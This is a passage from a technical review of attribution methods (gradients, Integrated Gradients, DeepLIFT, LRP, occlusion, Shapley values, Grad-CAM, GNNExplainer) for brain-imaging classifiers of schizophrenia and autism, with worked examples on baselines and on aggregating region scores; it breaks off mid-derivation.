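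In the normative approach, a region's score measures how far it deviates from what is normal, given the rest of that person's brain. It does not measure evidence for a diagnosis, because the network does not model any disorder. An old injury, an unfamiliar scanner or a harmless peculiarity can produce a large error. In a class-conditional model, the same oddity would produce a large error under both labels, and the two errors would largely cancel. However, the normative approach needs no patients for training, and it can flag people who are each unusual in their own way, whom a model of the typical patient would miss.

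Both methods have difficulty locating an abnormality. In Pinaya and colleagues' schizophrenia data, the reconstruction errors of the lateral ventricles were among those that differed most between patients and controls. For the left lateral ventricle, Cliff's delta (the chance that a random patient scores higher than a random control, minus the chance of the reverse) was 0.41 for reconstruction error but only 0.05 for volume. The researchers explain that a region's error can rise because its relation to other regions has changed, even if its own size has not. Conversely, the third ventricle and the left insula differed in raw measurements but not significantly in reconstruction error. Pinaya and colleagues advise reading the result as a pattern spread over the brain, and this advice also applies to the thalamus in Matsubara's model.

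*PsyDrift* (2026) scores autism with a diffusion model that uses healthy people as its reference. Its inputs come from an encoder trained with diagnostic labels, so the deviation score is not independent of the diagnosis. A separate model of brain structure seemed to show larger errors for autistic people in frontal and temporoparietal areas. According to the paper, maps of these errors are not used in the functional score, do not explain it, and "do not establish regional biomarkers".

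## Scores from gradients, relevance rules and occlusion

Matsubara's region scores require a classifier that reconstructs scans. Most psychiatric classifiers instead predict a diagnosis directly from a scan, so researchers explain them with methods that work on almost any trained network. Some use the network's gradients, some pass its output backwards through the layers by fixed rules, and others change part of the scan and record how the output changes.

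Let $f(x)$ be the model's output and $x_i$ one of its inputs, which may be a region's signal in one frame, a correlation or a voxel. The output is usually the probability of "patient" or the log-odds, and the choice affects the scores. The same small change in log-odds changes the probability about 25 times less at 0.99 than at 0.5, so averaging gradients of the probability over a group gives less weight to people whom the model classifies confidently.

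### Gradients

The simplest score is the partial derivative

$$s_i=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

which measures how fast the output would change if input $i$ rose slightly. Many papers use its absolute value, which gives the strength of the response but not whether it favours "patient" or "control". Gradient times input, $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, instead estimates how much the input's present value adds to the output, compared with a value of zero.

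Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference between gradients and gradient times input with two investments that together grow to $1.05x_1+10x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if someone put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, gradient times input gives 105,000 and 10,000, so most of the final capital came from the first. Likewise, a brain region can have a large gradient and still contribute little to one person's diagnosis.

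Both scores fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so both scores are zero even though the output depends entirely on $x$.

Gradients of deep networks also vary erratically between nearly identical inputs. SmoothGrad averages them over $N$ copies of the scan with random noise $\epsilon_n$ added:

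$$s_i=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial f(x+\epsilon_n)}{\partial x_i}$$

Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that SmoothGrad's average gradient is the gradient of a blurred version of the model. More noise makes the scores steadier but the blurred model less like the original. If researchers take absolute values before averaging, the result is no longer the gradient of any blurred model. In functional scans, the noise also weakens connectivity. If two regions' signals each have a variance of 1, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each shrinks their correlation by a fifth. SmoothGrad therefore evaluates a time-series classifier on scans with unusually weak connections.

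### Integrated Gradients and completeness

Sundararajan and colleagues solved the levelling-off problem with Integrated Gradients. The user picks a baseline $x'$, a reference input meant to represent the absence of signal. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the scan, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the distance each input has travelled:

$$IG_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

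In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average gradient of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives the input the full credit of 1.

This is an instance of completeness, the property that the scores add up to the output minus the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_i IG_i=f(x)-f(x')$$

Along the path, the output changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. Integrating this rate from $\alpha=0$ to $\alpha=1$ gives both the total change in output and the sum of the scores, which proves that the two are equal. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over steps along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, and they advise users to check this.

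They also recommend a baseline whose output is close to zero, so that the scores divide up the output itself. A classifier's log-odds are zero when it gives both classes equal probability, but it may not do so for an empty scan. If it gives an empty scan a 70% probability of "patient", the baseline log-odds are already 0.85, and the region scores don't account for that amount.

Completeness fixes the total of the region scores but not how it is divided among the regions. Any smooth path from the baseline to the scan gives the same total, but a curved path may divide it differently from a straight one. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with the same values and interchangeable roles in the model. This is a good reason to prefer the straight line, but it doesn't show that the scores match anything in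 the brain.

### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

DeepLIFT, which *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) sets out, also compares the scan with a baseline, but needs only one backward pass. It runs the network on both inputs and records the activity of every unit. Where a unit turns its summed input $z$ into an activity $g(z)$, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule replaces the derivative with the ratio

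$$m=\frac{g(z)-g(z')}{z-z'}$$

where $z'$ is the unit's summed input at the baseline. The program combines these ratios with the network's weights, as it would combine derivatives, and multiplies the result by $x_i-x'_i$.

DeepLIFT's scores are complete as long as the network only adds signals and passes them through such units. Ancona and colleagues show that completeness fails when the network multiplies signals. This matters for scans because recurrent networks, which are common for time series, multiply signals to control what information they retain, and attention layers also multiply signals.

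Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output $f(x)$ as a stock of "relevance" and shares it out backwards, one layer at a time. Under the common ε-rule, unit $i$ receives

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_iw_{ij}}{\sum_{k}a_{k}w_{kj}+b_j\pm\varepsilon}\,R_j$$

from the units $j$ in the next layer. Here $a_i$ is its activity, $w_{ij}$ the weight of its connection to unit $j$, and $b_j$ a constant (bias) added to unit $j$. The small number $\varepsilon$, given the same sign as the rest of the denominator, prevents division by zero. According to the tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021), it also absorbs relevance when the inputs to a unit are weak or contradict each other.

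The aim is to conserve relevance, so that the final scores add up to $f(x)$. As the rule is written, however, the biases absorb some of the relevance, so the total equals $f(x)$ only if the network has no biases and $\varepsilon$ is negligible. Ancona and colleagues prove that the ε-rule gives the same scores as gradient times input in networks built from rectified linear units, which output $\max(0,z)$. These units are among the most common, so when a paper reports that the two methods agree, the reason may be that they are the same calculation.

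Another weakness of LRP and DeepLIFT is that their scores can depend on how a network computes its output as well as on the output itself. Sundararajan and colleagues construct two networks that give identical outputs for every input. At $x_1=3$, $x_2=1$, with zero as the baseline, DeepLIFT gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for one network and 2 and −1 for the other. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and Shapley values among the other methods that avoid this problem.

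### Occlusion and Shapley values

Occlusion is the most direct method. It replaces a region's inputs with baseline values and measures how far the output falls:

$$O_R=f(x)-f(x\text{ with region }R\text{ set to }x')$$

Occlusion needs no derivatives and can remove a whole region at once, but it removes only one region at a time. If either of two regions is enough for a diagnosis, as in $f=\min(1,x_1+x_2)$ at $(1,1)$, removing just one doesn't change the output. Both regions therefore get a score of zero, although removing both would reduce the output from 1 to 0. This could easily happen with the left and right thalamus.

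Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by adding the regions in every possible order and averaging the change in output that each one brings. For $n$ regions,

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $v(S)$ is the output when only the regions in the set $S$ keep their real values. In the example just given, each region gets 0.5. The scores are complete, but an exact calculation for 116 regions involves about $8\times10^{34}$ sets, so programs have to sample. The best-known family of approximations is SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

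Researchers must also decide what the model receives in place of a missing region. They can insert a baseline value or another person's value, or they can average the output over the values that are likely given the remaining regions. Suppose a model uses only the left thalamus, and the right thalamus always has the same signal. Inserted values give the left thalamus all the credit, while likely values split it equally between the two sides because either signal is enough to work out the output. Sarpong and Commey describe a continuing dispute over which version to use. For region scores, inserted values are better for finding which regions the model uses, while likely values are better for finding which regions contain the information, provided researchers can estimate those values.

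### Why correct scores can disagree

Consider a model whose output rises only when two regions are active together:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2-1)$$

A person has a signal of 1 in both regions, so the output is 1. The output at each of the baselines below is 0, so a complete set of scores must add up to 1.

| Method | Baseline | Score of region 1 | Score of region 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
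| Gradient times input | None | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| LRP, ε-rule | None | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Occlusion | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley values | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Occlusion gives each region a score of 1 because the output falls to zero when either is missing. Integrated Gradients starts with both regions at zero and raises them together. The output stays at zero until each region reaches 0.5, after which the gradient for each is 1. The average gradient over the path is therefore 0.5, which is each region's score. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead, region 1 is already at its final value, so region 2 produces the entire change in output and receives the full score of 1.

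All these scores are correct. Region 1 is indispensable to the joint effect, is credited with half of it, and explains none of the difference between this person and someone who already has a signal of 1 there. A paper that reports only that region 1 had a score of 0 omits the comparison for which that score is correct.

LRP's total is too high because it assigns a relevance of −1 to the model's bias of −1. Sarpong and Commey write the basic rule without the bias in the denominator, which gives scores of 0.5 and 0.5 here and conserves the total. Two papers that report LRP scores may therefore have used rules that give different scores.

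Two methods can disagree even when both are complete and use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at (1, 3), with a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value along the whole path, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

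Ancona and colleagues prove that none of gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, ε-rule LRP, DeepLIFT and occlusion can predict the effect of removing every possible set of inputs, unless the model behaves linearly. A better formula can't fully remove this limitation, because one number per region isn't enough to describe how regions act together. If two methods rank the regions of the same classifier differently, researchers should first check that both explain the same output and use the same baseline.

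### What a baseline means for brain data

Software often sets the baseline to zero by default. *An interpretable generative multimodal neuroimaging-genomics framework for decoding Alzheimer's disease* (2024), for instance, used zeros for both structural and resting functional scans. The meaning of zero depends on how the researchers prepared the data.

In a normalised time series, zero is the region's own average, so an all-zero baseline represents a brain in which no region's signal fluctuates. Normalisation gives every region a variance of 1, so the training data contain no such scan and the model's output for it is an extrapolation. The factor $x_i-x'_i$ also gives a score of zero to every frame in which a region is at its average, however strongly the model responds there.

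The problem is worse for networks that compute correlations from the time series or renormalise each region's signal themselves. Multiplying one region's signal by a positive constant leaves its correlations unchanged, and so leaves the output unchanged. Setting the derivative with respect to that constant to zero gives, for every region $i$,

$$\sum_t x_{ti}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ti}}=0$$

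Gradient times input, summed over the scan, is therefore exactly zero for every region, including those the network relies on most. Integrated Gradients from an all-zero baseline fails in the same way, because each point on its path is a scaled-down copy of the scan with the same correlations. The output changes only in a jump at the baseline, where correlations are undefined. Researchers who take absolute values before summing over frames will still get a ranking and may never notice the problem.

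Random noise can replace zeros as the baseline. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) explains an EEG-based depression classifier using both an all-zero baseline and noise with the mean and variance of the training data. This noise keeps the signal's normal size but destroys its pattern over time. Scores computed against it therefore describe the effect of the pattern rather than the presence of a signal, which is closer to what psychiatric researchers want to know.

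Zero has a clearer meaning in a correlation matrix, where it means that two regions do not fluctuate together. Every matrix on a straight path from "no correlations" to a person's matrix is a possible correlation matrix. However, occluding a single connection by setting its correlation to zero can produce an impossible one. For example, if region A correlates at 0.9 with both B and C, then B and C must correlate with each other at 0.62 or more. Setting all of one region's correlations to zero avoids this problem, because the result describes a region that fluctuates independently of the rest.

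In an ordinary structural image, zero is black and the fluid in the ventricles is nearly black. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline will therefore give ventricle voxels almost no credit, even if the classifier relies on enlarged ventricles. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) describes the same fault in skin cancer images, where a black baseline gives dark melanomas no importance. If researchers first rescale brightness to an average of zero, a baseline of zero is a uniform grey, and the fault largely moves to tissue of average brightness.

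An average person is often a better baseline than an empty scan. *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (2021) used the average patient as the baseline for a prostate cancer model, on the grounds that a patient whose features contain no information makes little sense. In psychiatry, using the average healthy control as the baseline would give scores that explain why the model's output for a person differs from its output for that control. A connection whose value equals the control average would get a score of zero, even if the model relied on it heavily. Expected Gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients, reduces dependence on any single baseline by averaging the scores over many baselines drawn from real scans.

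### Why Grad-CAM maps are coarse

Grad-CAM is popular for convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image and produce a stack of feature maps. It uses the last convolutional layer. If $A^k_v$ is the value of feature map $k$ at position $v$, and the layer has $Z$ positions, then

$$\alpha_k=\frac1Z\sum_v\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_v},\qquad \text{map}_v=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k\alpha_kA^k_v\Big)$$

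The resulting map shows where the features that favour a diagnosis are active. The maximum removes evidence against the diagnosis, so a map for "patient" cannot show regions that moved the model's output towards "control". The scores also do not satisfy completeness.

Researchers choose the last layer because, as *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) notes, it should offer the best compromise between meaningful features and spatial detail. But networks lower the image's resolution as they process it. If a scan has 192 1-millimetre voxels along each side and the network halves the resolution five times, the last layer has only 6 positions per side. Each position covers a cube 32 millimetres across, which could contain an entire thalamus and parts of neighbouring regions.

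Software then stretches the small map to the size of the scan and smooths it, which makes it look more detailed than it is. Shrinking loses more spatial detail in three dimensions than in two. Halving each dimension five times merges 1,024 pixels of a photograph into one position, but 32,768 voxels of a scan. Averaging such a map within the 116 regions of the AAL atlas produces 116 scores, but neighbouring small regions will get similar scores regardless of which regions the model used.

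Methods that score individual voxels avoid this limit. In *Explainable 3D vision transformer framework for detecting brain anomalies*, Jiménez-Farfán, Constantine-Macias and colleagues (2026) applied Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation to structural scans of 364 people with Parkinson's disease, some of whom also had apathy or problems with impulse control. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. The researchers had first filtered the scans to keep only edges, so a high score marks a boundary between tissues, not the amount of tissue in a region. The maps differed between the groups, although standard measurements such as cortical thickness did not. The researchers made the maps from the full dataset, including scans the model had trained on, so the differences may partly reflect what it had memorised.

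### Pooling, attention and GNNExplainer in graph networks

In the most common graph neural network design, a node's features are its region's correlations with all other regions. Each layer updates every node's features using those of the nodes connected to it. Chan and colleagues found that researchers take region scores from the network's pooling layers, as well as from Integrated Gradients and a separate method called GNNExplainer.

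A pooling layer shrinks the graph by keeping only some nodes. In a typical version, the network learns a vector $p$, gives node $i$ with features $h_i$ the score $h_i\cdot p/\lVert p\rVert$, and keeps the nodes with the highest scores. Researchers then report the regions that survive most often. Survival is an unreliable sign that a region contributed to the prediction, because later layers may not use a surviving node, and a discarded node may already have passed its information to its neighbours. The score also doesn't show whether a region shifts the prediction towards "patient" or "control".

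Attention weights have a similar weakness. An attention layer computes a weighted sum $\sum_j a_jv_j$, where the weights $a_j$ add up to 1 and $v_j$ is the signal from region $j$. A region with a weight of 0.9 and a signal of 0 contributes nothing to this sum, while a region with a weight of 0.1 and a signal of 5 contributes 0.5. Ranking the regions by attention would still put the first one higher.

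Even the products $a_jv_j$ describe only one layer. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that inputs can affect the output by routes that bypass attention, and Sarpong and Commey cite research in which very different attention weights led to nearly the same prediction. Attention weights may still help researchers form hypotheses about the model, which they can then test by removing regions.

GNNExplainer works on a finished network. It looks for a small part of the graph that is enough to reproduce the prediction, by learning a mask $M$ over the edges:

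$$\min_M\;-\log p_{\hat y}\big(A\odot\sigma(M),\,X\big)+\lambda\sum_{i,j}\sigma(M_{ij})$$

Here $A$ contains the edges, $X$ contains the node features, $\hat y$ is the original prediction, and $\sigma$ maps each mask value to between 0 and 1. The first term is small when the masked graph still gives the original prediction, and the second penalises keeping many edges. If two connections carry the same information, the mask may keep either one, and the choice can depend on the mask's random starting values.

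In brain graphs, researchers usually compute both the edges and the node features from the same correlations. When GNNExplainer removes the edge between the thalamus and the motor cortex, for example, their correlation is still in the features of both nodes, so an important connection can look dispensable. Researchers can avoid this by masking the features and the edge together.

### Classifiers of autism and schizophrenia

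A research group at Stanford University applied Integrated Gradients to a spatiotemporal deep neural network (stDNN). The network takes the time series of 246 brain regions directly as input, applies filters along the time axis, averages the results over the scan and outputs a probability. It separated autistic females from autistic males, rather than autistic people from controls, with 86% accuracy in 678 people. If the sample had the usual ratio of about four diagnosed males to each female, a classifier that always answered "male" would be 80% accurate.

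The group calculated a score for every region at every time point, took the median across the five trained versions of the network, and kept the top 5%. The top scores were mainly in the motor cortex, the parietal and lateral occipital cortex, and parts of the temporal lobe involved in language. The method also produced an individual map for each participant. The network's last layer also received a code for the scanning site, but the maps do not include that code's contribution.

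*Stochastic Optimal Control for Continuous-Time fMRI Representation Learning* (2025) applied Integrated Gradients to a schizophrenia classifier trained on HCP-EP, a collection of scans from people in early psychosis. It took the absolute value of each region's score, then rescaled the scores within each person. The ten highest-scoring regions included the right postcentral gyrus, which processes touch, and the superior occipital gyri on both sides, which process vision. Taking absolute values loses the main advantage of Integrated Gradients, which is that the scores add up to the change in the classifier's output. It also gives the same rank to regions that push the output equally strongly towards "control" and towards "patient".

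Occlusion suits connectivity matrices because a region corresponds to one row and one column. In *Sparsity‐guided multiple functional connectivity patterns for classification of schizophrenia via convolutional network*, Yu, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a network on 57 patients and 68 controls, using ten versions of each person's matrix that kept different numbers of connections. The network reached 78.2% accuracy. They then set each of the 7,140 connections to zero in turn, in all ten versions, and measured how much the trained network's accuracy fell. They tested whole regions the same way, by setting a region's row and column to zero.

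Three of the ten most important connections involved the thalamus, and three involved the right lingual gyrus, a visual area. Regions with consistently high scores included the thalamus on both sides and the right supplementary motor area.

Yu and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy rather than the change in each person's output. Accuracy changes only when someone's predicted label switches between "patient" and "control". If removing a region cuts a patient's predicted probability of being a patient from 0.95 to 0.55, accuracy does not change. In a sample of 125, each person accounts for 0.8 percentage points of accuracy, so a single run can distinguish few of the 7,140 connections, although averaging over ten repetitions helps. The drop in accuracy also depends on the true diagnoses, as Matsubara's contribution weight does.

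Their formula for region scores adds another complication. If $D_n$ is the exponential of the drop in accuracy for region $n$, the score is

$$C_n=\frac{D_n-\min D}{\max D-\min D}$$

The top region always gets 1 and the bottom region 0, even if no removal changed accuracy much. The scores in between depend on the units of accuracy. Suppose the drops range from 0 to 5 percentage points. A region with a drop of 2.5 points scores 0.49 if accuracy is a fraction and 0.08 if it is a percentage. The ranking within a single run is the same either way, but the choice of units can change the ranking once researchers average the scores over runs.

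### How these scores differ from reconstruction error

Gradients, relevance rules and occlusion all measure how a region's signal affects a model's output, whereas reconstruction error measures how well the signal fits each diagnosis. Researchers can compare the two kinds of score directly by applying any of the first three methods to the log-odds that a class-conditional generative model outputs.

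The two regions from the earlier worked example, both with a signal of 0.8, show the difference. The decoder's predictions for region A differed between the diagnoses in their mean, while those for region B differed only in their range. The regions' contributions to the log-odds for the right diagnosis, as functions of the signal $x$, are $1.6x-0.64$ for A and $0.69-1.5(x-0.8)^2$ for B.

| Score | Region A | Region B |
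|---|---|---|
| Contribution weight | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Gradient of the log-odds | 1.60 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients from a signal of 0 | 1.28 | 0.96 |

Region B has the higher contribution weight, but its gradient is zero because its signal exactly equals the value expected under the correct diagnosis, so a small change in either direction would have almost no effect. Integrated Gradients ranks region A first. The method's scores for the two regions add up to 2.24, the change in log-odds from a scan in which both signals are zero, while the contribution weights add up to the log-odds, 1.33.

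That example held the latent variable fixed. In a real model, a region also affects the log-odds through the latent variable, and the contribution weight omits this indirect effect. The gradient of the full log-odds includes it if the gradient is computed through the encoder as well as the decoder. Applied this way to Matsubara's model, Integrated Gradients would divide the entire change in log-odds among the regions, including the part that the contribution weights leave unassigned. It would also work for a new patient whose diagnosis is unknown. However, the researchers would have to choose a baseline. The contribution weight does not need one because it compares the two diagnoses on the same scan.

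## Combining scores over voxels, connections, time and subjects

The schizophrenia model of Matsubara and colleagues gives a contribution weight to each of 116 regions, in about 152 frames, for each of 165 people. Their published result reduces these roughly 2.9 million weights to a ranking of ten regions. Researchers who explain other classifiers must also reduce many scores to a few, often starting from voxels or connections. They have to decide which scores to add, average or leave out, and any of these decisions can change which region ranks first.

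### Voxels and region size

The simplest way to turn voxel scores into a region score is to add them up, but this favours large regions. In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019) found that, for a classifier of Alzheimer's disease, a region's summed relevance depended strongly on its size. They therefore also calculated relevance density, which is the mean relevance over the region's voxels, and gain, which is the region's summed relevance divided by its average sum in healthy controls.

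Even when voxel scores contain no information, large regions tend to have the most extreme sums and small regions the most extreme means. If the scores are independent noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a region of 10,000 voxels will typically have a sum about 100 away from zero and a mean about 0.01 away. For a region of 100 voxels, the figures are 10 and 0.1. Real voxel scores resemble those of their neighbours, which weakens both effects but doesn't remove them. The mean also dilutes small clusters of high scores, so a large region can rank low even if the model relies heavily on one part of it.

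Gain is unstable when controls have almost no relevance in a region, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero. Böhle and colleagues compared the top ten regions under five settings of LRP. The lists overlapped most for the sum, less for density and least for gain. This overlap is a poor reason to prefer the sum, because region sizes are the same under every setting, so a ranking that largely follows size will be stable whatever the model uses.

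*Brain Structural Saliency Over The Ages* (2022), which explains a model of brain ageing, scores each region by the share of its voxels with very high positive relevance. This corrects for region size but ignores how far each voxel's relevance is above the cut-off.

If the classifier takes region averages as input instead of voxels, there are no voxel scores to combine, but region size still affects the scores. Averaging over more voxels cancels more noise, so large regions tend to have cleaner signals, and classifiers rely more on clean signals.

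### Splitting one region into two

An atlas can also change a region's rank by dividing it. Suppose the left thalamus scores 10 and the next two regions score 7 and 6. Suppose also that a finer atlas splits the thalamus into halves with nearly the same signal.

| Type of score | Score of each half | Ranks of the halves |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of voxel scores | 5 | 3rd and 4th |
| Mean of voxel scores | 10 | 1st and 2nd |
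| Contribution weight | About 10 | 1st and 2nd |
| Weight in a retrained linear model with a ridge penalty | About 5 | 3rd and 4th |

A ridge penalty applies to squared weights, so it splits the weight evenly between two inputs that carry the same information. A penalty on absolute weights may instead give nearly all the weight to one of them, so that the other ranks near the bottom.

Results from two atlases should be compared only after merging the finer regions, and how to merge them depends on the score. Consider a region that scores 10 in one atlas and is split into two halves in the other. If the score is a sum over voxels, adding the scores of the halves gives the original 10. If the score is the contribution weight, adding them gives 20 because the model counts the same evidence twice, so they should be averaged.

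### From connections to regions

Classifiers that read functional connectivity produce a score for each pair of regions. A common rule comes from Tang, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Identify schizophrenia using resting-state functional connectivity*. They trained a linear classifier on 22 patients and 22 controls, using the 4,005 correlations between 90 regions, and assigned half of each connection's weight to each end. If $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection between regions $i$ and $j$, the score of region $i$ is

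$$R_i=\frac12\sum_{j\neq i}|w_{ij}|$$

Halving makes the region scores add up to the total weight of all connections but does not change the ranking. The fusiform gyrus, which helps people recognise faces and objects, ranked first.

A region's score under this rule does not show whether its connections were weaker or stronger in patients. Tang and colleagues list 29 altered connections of the right fusiform gyrus. In patients, 20 were weaker, including the one to the right lingual gyrus, and 9 were stronger, including the one to the right inferior temporal gyrus. The region's score would be the same if all 29 had been weaker.

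The rule also cannot show which end of a connection is abnormal. If only the connection between the thalamus and the motor cortex has any weight, both regions get the same score, even if the disorder affects only one of them.

Adding absolute values also lets noise accumulate. Suppose each of a region's 89 connections has a random weight with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, except for one real connection with a weight of 10. The region's score is then about 4.6 higher than the average for regions with only random weights. But those regions' scores have a standard deviation of about 2.8, and the atlas has 88 of them, so at least one will usually score higher than the region with the real connection. In a list of individual connections ranked by absolute weight, the real connection would be at the top.

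### Frames

In the scan that Matsubara and colleagues illustrate, the left thalamus had its large weights in isolated frames such as 33 and 38. The following example uses invented numbers to compare a region with this pattern to one that contributes steadily.

| Summary over nine frames | Region P: 3 in two frames, 0 in seven | Region Q: 0.7 in every frame |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Maximum | 3 | 0.7 |
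| Share of frames above 0.5 | 22% | 100% |
| Share of frames above 1 | 22% | 0% |

The two regions score almost equally on the mean, P scores higher on the maximum, and either can score higher on the share of frames, depending on the threshold. The mean is useful for Matsubara's model because the log-odds are a sum over frames, so multiplying a region's mean weight by the number of frames gives its total contribution. The maximum does not give this total. It also tends to be higher in longer scans, which offer more chances for an extreme value, and a single frame spoiled by head movement can determine it.

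The peak at frame 33 was also more abrupt than the network's input signals. The researchers had filtered out cycles shorter than 10 seconds, or several frames, so no region's signal should rise and fall within one frame. The peak may therefore reflect how the network responds to a small change in its inputs rather than a brief event in the thalamus.

Researchers can also measure how concentrated the scores are in time. In *Towards greater neuroimaging classification transparency via the integration of explainability methods*, Ellis, Miller and Calhoun (2023) did this for a classifier of dynamic connectivity, using scans of 151 people with schizophrenia and 160 controls. They calculated how much each connection's scores would have to move along the scan to become evenly spread. Scores looked more concentrated in controls than in patients, but the differences were not statistically significant.

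### Signed and absolute averages over people

Positive and negative scores cancel in a signed average. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents this, but it also raises the scores of regions that contain only noise. In the following example, positive scores favour the output "patient".

| Region | Scores in patients | Signed mean | Mean of absolute values | Mean after setting negatives to zero |
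|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 in half, −2 in half | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | +1 in everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | Noise with a standard deviation of 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The signed mean shows which regions push patients towards the right diagnosis, and the absolute mean shows which regions the model responds to. Readers can distinguish all three regions if a paper reports the signed mean and the spread between people.

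Averaging absolute scores tends to produce maps in which the whole brain seems to matter, because noise cannot cancel. *Brain-PACE* (2026) presents a group map of absolute Integrated Gradients scores for a model that predicts the interval between scans. The map highlights parts of every lobe, the thalamus and the brainstem. The model may use all of these regions, but an absolute map alone is weak evidence that it does. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, as in the last column. *Detecting schizophrenia with 3D structural brain MRI using deep learning* averages such maps over all patients, so regions like A and B would look identical.

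Scores also depend on whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging. Tang and colleagues trained their classifier 44 times, leaving out one person each time, and took absolute values before averaging over the versions. A connection whose weight changed sign between versions could therefore still get a high score.

### Scaling, weighting and choosing people

People whom the model classifies confidently tend to have larger scores and so dominate an average. Ellis and colleagues prevented this by rescaling each person's absolute scores to add up to 100. But a rise in one region then lowers the others. Suppose the motor cortex has a raw score of 50 in both patients and controls, while the thalamus has 50 in controls and 100 in patients. After rescaling, the motor cortex has a score of 50 in controls but 33 in patients.

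Averaging weights over datasets without rescaling them can distort the result. Lei, Pinaya and colleagues (2019), in *Integrating machining learning and multimodal neuroimaging to detect schizophrenia*, trained support vector machines on five datasets separately and averaged each region's absolute weights over all five. In the classifiers that used the similarity of grey matter between regions, the right middle frontal gyrus made the top ten with an average of 0.0318, mainly because its weight was 0.0722 in one dataset. In another it was only 0.0099. Without the dataset where its weight was high, it would have ranked last among the ten.

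That dataset was ds000030, which Matsubara's group used, and it had the lowest balanced accuracy of the five for this measure, at 60.9%. A support vector machine's weights get larger as the gap between the two groups narrows, so large weights can indicate a difficult dataset rather than an important region. Dividing each dataset's weights by their total before averaging would have given the five datasets equal influence on the average.

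Unequal group sizes have a similar effect. Matsubara and colleagues adjusted their average for the number of people in each group and the number of frames per person. One way to do this is

$$\mathcal W(k)=\frac12\sum_{y\in\{0,1\}}\frac1{N_y}\sum_{i:\,y_i=y}\frac1{T_i}\sum_t\mathcal W(i,t,k)$$

where $N_y$ is the number of people with diagnosis $y$ and $T_i$ is the number of frames for person $i$. Consider a region with a weight of 2 in patients and 0 in controls. With 48 patients and 117 controls, its plain average is 0.58, which puts it below a region with a weight of 0.7 in everyone. With the adjustment it scores 1 and comes out ahead.

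Some researchers average only over people whom the model classified correctly, because the explanation of a wrong answer may reveal little about the disorder. But the scores add up to the output that determines whether the model is correct, so this selection can raise the regional averages. Suppose 100 regions have scores for the right diagnosis that are pure noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model is correct whenever their total is positive. Every region then averages about 0.08 among correctly classified people, instead of 0. The increase is proportional to a region's variance, so a region with twice the standard deviation of the others gains four times as much and moves up the ranking.

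It is safer to show the groups separately, as Böhle and colleagues did. In their LRP maps, healthy people misclassified as having Alzheimer's disease had relevance in much the same areas as patients, but less of it. Showing only the patients would have hidden that these areas also produce false positives.

Scores for people in the training set can reflect patterns the model memorised. *Explainable 3D CNNs link regional and network level disruption* (2025), a study of Parkinson's disease, avoids this by using cross-validation and taking each person's map from the one version of the network not trained on that person's scan. The group map then combines scores from several versions of the network, and these scores may need rescaling. Matsubara and colleagues do not say whether they averaged over training subjects or held-out ones.

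### What statistical tests on score maps show

Researchers often test whether a region's scores differ between patients and controls. *Explainable concept mappings of MRI* (2024) does this for Alzheimer's disease with the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares the ranks of two groups' values. A significant result shows that the model's scores differ between the groups, but not necessarily that their brains do.

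A linear model shows why. If its output is a weighted sum of region signals, region $i$ gets a score of $w_i(x_i-x'_i)$, where $x'_i$ is the baseline. The difference between the groups' mean scores is then

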